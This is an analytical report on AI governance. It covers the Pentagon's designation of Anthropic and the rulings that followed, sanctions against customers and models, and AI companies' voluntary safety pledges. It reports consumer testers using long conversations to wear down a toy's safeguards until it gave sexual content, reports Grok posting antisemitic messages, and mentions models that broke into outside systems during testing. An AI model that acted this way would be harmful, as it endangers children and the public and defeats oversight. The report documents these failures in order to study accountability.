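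She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A response could have corrected Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic has no means of doing this, and the government later dropped the point. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

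The designation also did not fit the wording of section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms does none of these things. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and Michael, its negotiator, provided the risk assessment, although the rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

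Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

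The central question was the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean arranging or controlling how something works, with or without bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but good intentions wouldn't change whether it manipulates Claude in this sense.

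The majority then considered whether the Pentagon had reason to worry. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been the dispute over Claude's use in the overseas operation. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when needed, a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges held that the president and the secretary of war should weigh such risks.

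The evidence for that worry was thin. The one refusal described in detail in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court counted refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. The government's argument is stronger for future models, because Anthropic trains each replacement and testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That is equally true of the models the Pentagon would buy instead.

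The two rulings are compatible because they apply different statutes. The 2018 law covers a person who manipulates a product, while the other statute requires an adversary who subverts one, so a company can fall under the first and not the second. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court accepted as reasonable Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the 2018 law didn't require one.

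The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had acted to punish speech. The D.C. appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards was enough. Both courts cited the Pentagon's willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic. The appeals judges took it to show that the company's advocacy had not bothered the Pentagon, while Lin took it to show that the Pentagon never believed the company was dangerous. Both judgments can take effect because they concern different orders, but the courts disagreed about why the same officials acted in the same week.

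Lin's account of the motive is more convincing for Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond what was needed to remove Claude from military systems. The motives for the narrower exclusion were mixed, because the Pentagon had wanted the clause for months before anyone spoke to the press.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only manipulation that is similarly subversive or deceptive to the acts listed before it, sabotage and the introduction of malicious functions. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that any contractor whose terms the secretary dislikes must now agree to his demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

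National Law Review applied the majority's reading to ordinary software. A supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. If both are supply chain risks, the definition excludes very few software companies, and they must rely mostly on the secretary's restraint for protection. The majority's reading of the word is possible, but Henderson's gives the law a limit that Congress probably intended.

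### After the rulings

Lin's decision did not lift the label. In early September, Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*), and the appeals court soon confirmed that the label still applied.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to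 take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Meanwhile the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and so may contractors on work unrelated to the Pentagon. It can be hard to tell which work is unrelated. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool built on Claude that indirectly supports a defence contract, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

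Michael defended the label again on CNBC on 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, a site sympathetic to the administration, had reported in September that Anthropic permitted weapons development but not autonomous weapons. Michael's description doesn't match the two limits over which the talks broke down, though he may have had older or more general terms in mind.

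### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Axios reported that by February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed that, in their work with the military, they would lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. At the time, the military used their models only on unclassified systems, but the Pentagon wanted all three companies to accept "all lawful purposes" on classified systems too. A senior official claimed that one had already agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official, who had a reason to make Anthropic look isolated, didn't name the company that had agreed.

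OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which suggests that OpenAI was relying on technical protections where Anthropic had insisted on contract terms. In a memorandum to his staff, which The Information published and Lin's order quotes, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion doesn't show that OpenAI's protections were ineffective. Still, in any such deal, a safety layer limits the military only if the military can't switch it off and somebody outside the military can tell whether it works.

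Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. But the brief could not make up for their employers' willingness to supply the Pentagon, which weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

### Enforcing a limit against a stronger partner

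Anthropic kept its promise in the sense that it never signed the clause. It could refuse because the Pentagon was asking for new terms, which a developer can always reject. It had far less power over the Claude models already running on military networks. Hegseth's order kept Claude in service for up to six months after the break, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war during that time. Anthropic had no way to check whether the military respected the two limits in those operations.

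Anthropic's only practical way to learn about a particular use was to ask its partner, Palantir. Someone at Anthropic apparently did, or at least said something that Palantir took for a question, and Palantir told the Pentagon. Palantir had good commercial reasons to side with the Pentagon, its larger customer. Michael then listed the question in his memorandum as evidence of hostility. Other developers will have noticed, and some will decide not to ask. A contract could avoid the problem by requiring regular reports on use or letting cleared inspectors read the logs, which would make such questions routine. The Pentagon would have to agree to this in advance, and it has shown little interest in letting a supplier oversee its use.

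Training is the only form of enforcement that stays with a model on a closed network, and the D.C. Circuit has now made trained refusals a legal ground for excluding the developer. Under that ruling, a written limit that the model isn't trained to follow gives the Pentagon less to object to, but it also does less to prevent forbidden uses. Unless the full court changes the ruling, developers who want military contracts have a reason to weaken trained refusals, even though these are more effective than written limits.

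The courts helped Anthropic mainly by limiting the damage to its business. Its finance staff estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and over a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Lin's orders removed the widest measures, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion in November. A smaller developer might not have survived until the first hearing. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon must respect limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can still pursue both, within the law, using any other model whose developer agrees.

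## Customers that broke usage rules, and a distributor that held a model back

The Pentagon was strong enough to punish Anthropic for insisting on its terms. Most customers lack that power, and a developer or cloud company can cut them off. OpenAI did this to a toymaker in November 2025, one day after a damaging report. That summer, Microsoft had taken seven weeks to switch off some of its services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Over the same months, Microsoft withheld a new model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from most of its cloud customers while it tested the model. These cases suggest that companies sanction customers quickly when the customer is small or the publicity is heavy, but later evidence supports only part of that explanation.

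### FoloToy's talking bear

The Singapore-based company FoloToy sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a microphone and speaker inside. The bear sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the owner could choose another on a web page.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes an annual toy safety report, bought Kumma and three other AI toys in 2025. It published the results on 13 November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy could not stay connected to the internet, so the group fully tested only three. Its researchers tried both brief exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on.

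Kumma did worst of the three toys. It gave likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Its safeguards against sexual content failed in longer conversations. When a researcher mentioned "kink" after harmless talk about the cartoon Peppa Pig, the bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it described sexual positions and brought up role-play themes that no researcher had mentioned. Murray and colleagues conceded that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and that the toys' answers varied between attempts. Still, the other two toys mostly deflected similar questions.

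Kumma gave some of its worst answers, including step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, when the researchers had switched it to a model from Mistral, a French developer. OpenAI could cut off access to its own models but had no control over Mistral's.

FoloToy broke a rule about how its bear behaved. OpenAI requires companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, quotes the wording OpenAI relied on, which bans using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18. OpenAI apparently allowed FoloToy to sell the bear. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let toymakers put them in products for small children, and Murray and colleagues reasonably asked why.

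OpenAI also told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but in its statements about FoloToy it did not claim to have caught the problem before PIRG did. On 14 November, the day after PIRG's report, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but according to Futurism it then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of them all.

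### How the bear came back

The audit took about a week. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, dates the relaunch to a Monday, apparently 24 November, while Bacon dates FoloToy's announcement to the following Friday. AFP (2025) found the bear on sale by 28 November. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules, but it cited no outside check. Harding (2025) noted in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so outsiders don't know what FoloToy would have had to do to regain access.

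It is unclear whether FoloToy regained access to OpenAI's models. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest models, among the choices on FoloToy's web page and concluded that OpenAI had seemingly lifted the suspension, but neither company confirmed this. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named a different supplier, the Coze platform from China's ByteDance. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that it was still blocking FoloToy, though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

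In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers several explanations. FoloToy may have lied about the model or opened a new account under another name. It may also have used one of the models whose weights OpenAI gives away, in which case the advertisement was still wrong. Or it could have bought access through another company with an OpenAI account. According to OpenAI, the sanction lasted at least four months, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it kept OpenAI's models out of the bear.

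The bear improved. When PIRG tested it again in December 2025, it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that PIRG also found improvements in its 2026 tests. The suspension may have helped, but FoloToy could replace the model fairly easily. Bad publicity and lost sales just before Christmas probably mattered at least as much.

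### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

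Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September, 50 days after the investigation appeared, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) gives the date). The wait was longer counting from the first press reports about the Israeli military and Azure, which the Associated Press and the *Guardian* had published earlier in the year, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

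Microsoft owned the computers that held the recordings but could not say what they contained. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company respects its customers' privacy and does not open their content in this kind of investigation. Its reviewers instead searched Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of how much Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands, but such records can't show whether the stored files are intercepted calls. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

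The obstacle was therefore Microsoft's own promise, whereas closed networks kept Anthropic from seeing how the Pentagon used Claude. There are good reasons for the promise, because hospitals, banks and foreign governments would hesitate to use a cloud whose owner read their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But it also makes Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce unless someone leaks information.

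Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith wrote only that the evidence supported "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting. AP went further, saying the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

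Microsoft may also have acted too late to affect the recordings. The *Guardian* reported in a follow-up story, partly reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the sources are right, Microsoft closed the storage more than a month after the recordings had gone, and the unit lost only the AI services and the convenience of staying with Microsoft.

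Microsoft could have frozen the account in August while it investigated, but few cloud companies would cut off part of a defence ministry based on a press report. Waiting gave the customer time to leave.

### Microsoft's hold on Grok 4

Microsoft also distributes models from many other developers to business customers, through a part of Azure that was called Azure AI Foundry in 2025. It was adding models quickly that year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to get xAI's Grok 3 onto the service in time for a Microsoft conference in May.

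On 8 July xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day, according to eWeek. Microsoft had been preparing to offer Grok 4 but announced no date.

Tom Warren of *The Verge* gave the first account of Microsoft's reasons on 7 August in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025). He reported that the posts had alarmed people inside Microsoft and that the company had spent July red teaming Grok 4, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A source described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft decided to give the model to only a handful of customers in a private preview. Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft would not give a statement attributable to a named spokesperson, so its reasons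 are known only second-hand.

No one had broken a usage policy when Microsoft held back Grok 4. The closest published rule is Microsoft's promise to pause deployment when it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but it hasn't said publicly that it was applying that promise to Grok 4. The warning came when xAI's own product misbehaved in public, and Microsoft's testers then found problems themselves. The press learned of the hold after it was already in place, so there was no delay between report and action to measure.

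Microsoft held Grok 4 back from general Azure customers until 29 September, 82 days after xAI launched it. In its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft said that it had safety-tested the model and had worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design". It turned on its own content filter by default and told customers to add their own checks and monitor the answers. The announcement did not mention the July posts or the early red-team results. By then Azure already offered two faster versions of Grok 4 and a Grok model for programming, so Microsoft had not been equally cautious with all of xAI's models.

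Outsiders therefore can't tell how the problem was solved. xAI may have retrained the model, or Microsoft may have decided that its filter was enough. Publishing the red-team results from both July and September would have shown how.

Microsoft lost little by holding Grok 4 back, because it had models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and others to sell, and no Azure customer had yet built anything on Grok 4. xAI wanted access to Microsoft's business customers. The dependence was reversed in Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

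### Does size or publicity explain the speed?

The customer's size seems to explain much of the difference in how quickly the companies acted. OpenAI suspended a small toymaker in a day, while Microsoft took 50 days to act against part of a defence ministry. Publicity can't account for the difference, since both stories made news around the world.

But the two violations also differed in how easy they were to prove. The conversations with GPT-4o had run through OpenAI's service, and PIRG had published long extracts of what Kumma said, in which anyone could see a breach of the rule. Microsoft had promised not to open its customer's files, so it had to infer what they contained from its own business records. Microsoft might have taken nearly as long with a small customer.

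The case of a second toymaker, Alilo, is harder to reconcile with the theory that small customers are punished quickly. Alilo, based in Shenzhen, advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In December 2025 PIRG released a video of the bunny discussing kink. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no activity from the company's web domain and was investigating. In November 2026 PIRG reported that the bunny had again given sexually explicit answers. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG reports, told a television station that the bunny's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes (KERO, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*).

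So a small company with bad publicity still had much the same toy on the market a year later. OpenAI may not be to blame, because Alilo's claim about the model could be false or out of date. Alilo's traffic could also have reached OpenAI through another company's account, in which case a search for Alilo's domain would probably miss it. A developer may struggle to enforce its rules even against a small customer with little bargaining power, because the customer can be hard to find.

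In March 2026, PIRG looked into how AI developers screen such customers. It found more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, although Google's terms forbid products aimed at children. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* cautions that some of these claims are doubtful, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems. PIRG's testers then signed up as developers. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time.

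Anthropic's screening also had a gap. The company requires organisations to accept extra terms before they offer its models to people under 18, but NBC News found that developers who registered as individuals never saw these terms.

Even a quick suspension is less effective if opening an account takes only an email address and a card, because a banned company can return under another name unless the developer checks who is behind the account. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors. Those classifiers might detect a returning company from its traffic, but they evidently did not stop Kumma's conversations in 2025.

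Publicity explains these cases better. OpenAI acted against FoloToy after a public report, and so did Microsoft against Unit 8200. In November 2026 Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for toys that PIRG had flagged, including the bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, which had given explicit answers and instructions for lighting a match. KERO reports that Amazon removed its listings while it investigated. Retailers may be better placed than AI developers to punish a toymaker, because a toymaker can quietly switch models but can't easily replace Amazon. Retailers also don't need to know which model a toy uses, and neither would a regulator enforcing an outright ban. According to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*, California already has a law of this kind for toys that contain a chatbot, and New York's legislature has approved a moratorium of its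 own.

Cases like these are bound to make publicity look important, though, because outsiders seldom hear about suspensions that result from a developer's own monitoring. OpenAI says it acts whenever it finds that a developer has broken its policies, and it may have closed many accounts that no journalist asked about. To judge how much publicity matters, outsiders would need figures that separate business customers from individuals and show how many violations the developer found itself, how long it took to act on each, and how many of the companies came back. A total count of closed accounts would not be enough, because it would mix toymakers with spammers and fraudsters.

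## How well companies kept their White House and Seoul pledges

A consumer group could buy FoloToy's bear and record it breaking OpenAI's rules. Checking whether a developer has kept a promise to a government is harder because most of the evidence is inside the company. The pledges that developers made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 did not assign anyone to collect that evidence. Researchers who searched public documents found proof that the companies had done about half of what they promised the White House.

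### The White House pledges

Seven companies made the White House pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to red-team their models with their own staff and outside experts, and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. They would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

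Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a company has released a report on a new model, which is supposed to include the safety tests the company ran. But the companies also committed "generally" to protecting children, which is hard to check because almost any large technology firm can point to something it does for children.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market. Read literally, it let a company slightly behind its rivals release its best model without having to report on it. The September version covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

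Neither version names anyone to monitor the companies or sets a penalty. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press in July 2023, noted that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the pledges "only a first step" and says that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges.

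### The Seoul pledges

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledges. The others included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025.

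AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

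The Seoul pledge is more specific than most of the White House ones. It specifies a document and a deadline, and includes a provision that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. However, the companies still choose their own thresholds. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. Like the White House pledges, the Seoul pledge specifies no monitor or penalty.

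When the companies signed, there was already some reason to doubt that they would keep their pledges. Four leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

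### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept their White House pledges. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own wording. On red-teaming, for example, they asked whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the pledge names.

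They then looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, system cards, research papers and policies. A search tool based on a language model helped them find documents they had missed. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes many of the disagreements to the pledges' vague wording.

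OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). The table shows where its points came from and how the 16 companies did on average.

| Promise | Questions | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | 92% |
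| Reporting on models | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 25 | 53% |

OpenAI lost points partly because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats or of a trust and safety team with enough resources or authority. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

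The paper's scores for protecting weights are inconsistent, so the result is either 17% or 23%. Each of the 16 companies could earn one point on each of three questions, for a total of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes 8 out of 48, or 17%, the figure in the paper's summary. The paper's table of individual scores also gives Palantir all three points, which makes 11 out of 48, or 23%. The 17% figure fits better with the written account, in which Palantir is among 11 companies with no points and no company got full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way, and at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their weights.

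The average of 53% is probably a little too high. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full credit for marking such content, which helped raise the score for marking to 92%. Without the four questions on marking, the overall average falls to 47%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers, had an average score of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap may come from applying the same pledges to very different firms.

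### What a zero and a one mean

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no sufficient public proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only the promise to report on new models committed the companies to publish much, so a company could protect its weights very well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some of that silence is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three weight-security questions. Others could presumably have done the same without helping thieves much.

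A score of one is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used only what the companies had deliberately published, and ignored leaks and press reports. A disclosure like Daniel Kokotajlo's about GPT-4 in India would therefore not have changed a score. The researchers also gave credit for actions that supported a commitment even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for child protection because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

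So the study measures how much of its compliance a company discloses, and companies with large policy teams are likely to do well on that. The results are more damaging to the pledges themselves, because two trained readers disagreed on a quarter of the answers. They wouldn't have if the promises had been clear and the companies had reported on them.

Asking the companies directly has its limits as well. *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories in 2024 and heard back from six, according to Wang and colleagues. In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's voluntary AI commitments, according to correspondence the institute released (Brennan Center, 2025). Amazon said in one reply that it was still waiting for information because of unexpected absences. Such delays can be innocent, but the pledges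 gave outsiders no right to an answer.

Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it says it has done about them. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove them.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google scored six out of seven on reporting in the study. On 25 March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, to the public without a system card.

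Google first said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card contained too little detail about safety testing. Google published more detail later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

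Google could defend itself by pointing to the wording of the pledges. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out its promises but sets no date for reporting on a particular model. The White House pledge promises reports for "all new significant model public releases" but doesn't say how soon after release they are due. But calling a release experimental is a poor excuse, because people were already using the model and safety tests are published so that outsiders can judge the risk while it matters. Either a promise to publish on the day of release or a definition of "release" would have settled the argument.

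Google's later record is better on this point. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a report assessing the model against the company's safety framework.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI didn't sign the White House pledges in 2023 or 2024, so Wang and colleagues didn't score it. At Seoul it promised a safety framework by the French summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. That month it published a document marked as a draft. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and it didn't properly explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which the Seoul text specifically requires.

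xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. The date passed in May with no new version, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. The finished framework appeared in August 2025, about six months after the summit. In the meantime xAI had launched Grok 4, the model that Microsoft was holding back from most of its cloud customers, without a system card. It published one in August as well.

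xAI's breach is clearer than Google's because xAI promised a specific document by a specific date. Outsiders could easily check whether it had been published on time. Yet xAI faced no known penalty under the Seoul pledges, and the text gave neither of the governments that announced them the power to impose one. The company eventually published the document, possibly because of the criticism, but by then Grok 4 had been on the market for more than a month.

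The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigned grades based on that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+ each, while Google DeepMind got a C and xAI a D. The experts could judge the quality of a company's safety work, which Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions couldn't measure. But the grades depend more on the judges' opinions, and they cover safety practice in general, so a D doesn't show that a company broke any particular pledge.

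### The accord of September 2026

Google and xAI both made new promises in 2026. On 29 September, their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during testing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

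The accord fits on a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
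- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future pledges be precise, aimed at the right companies and publicly verifiable. Of these recommendations, the accord best meets the second.

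The accord is only partly precise. It specifies which bodies a company must set up, and an outsider could tell whether a board committee exists. But it describes the required controls only as "robust", sets no capability thresholds, and doesn't define what makes an auditor independent of a company that chooses and pays it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they will largely write the standards they are later tested against.

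The accord's six signatories are a much more suitable group than the 16 companies that made the 2023 pledges, since all six train their own models. Even so, Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, takes on the same duties as OpenAI. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord also purports to represent companies that deploy frontier models, a far larger group, and that it isn't clear whether they will adopt it. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir did not sign, although all three supply other companies' models to customers.

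The accord fails on public verification because, as PYMNTS notes, it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The auditor reports to the company's own directors, who may keep the findings private. The text says the four layers will give the public confidence, but the public would have to take the directors' word for what the auditor found. In the 2023 pledges, by contrast, companies promised a public report on each significant model. The accord does add an outside check of the company's controls, whereas the 2023 text called for outside experts to test only the models. The value of that check depends on what the auditor gets to see.

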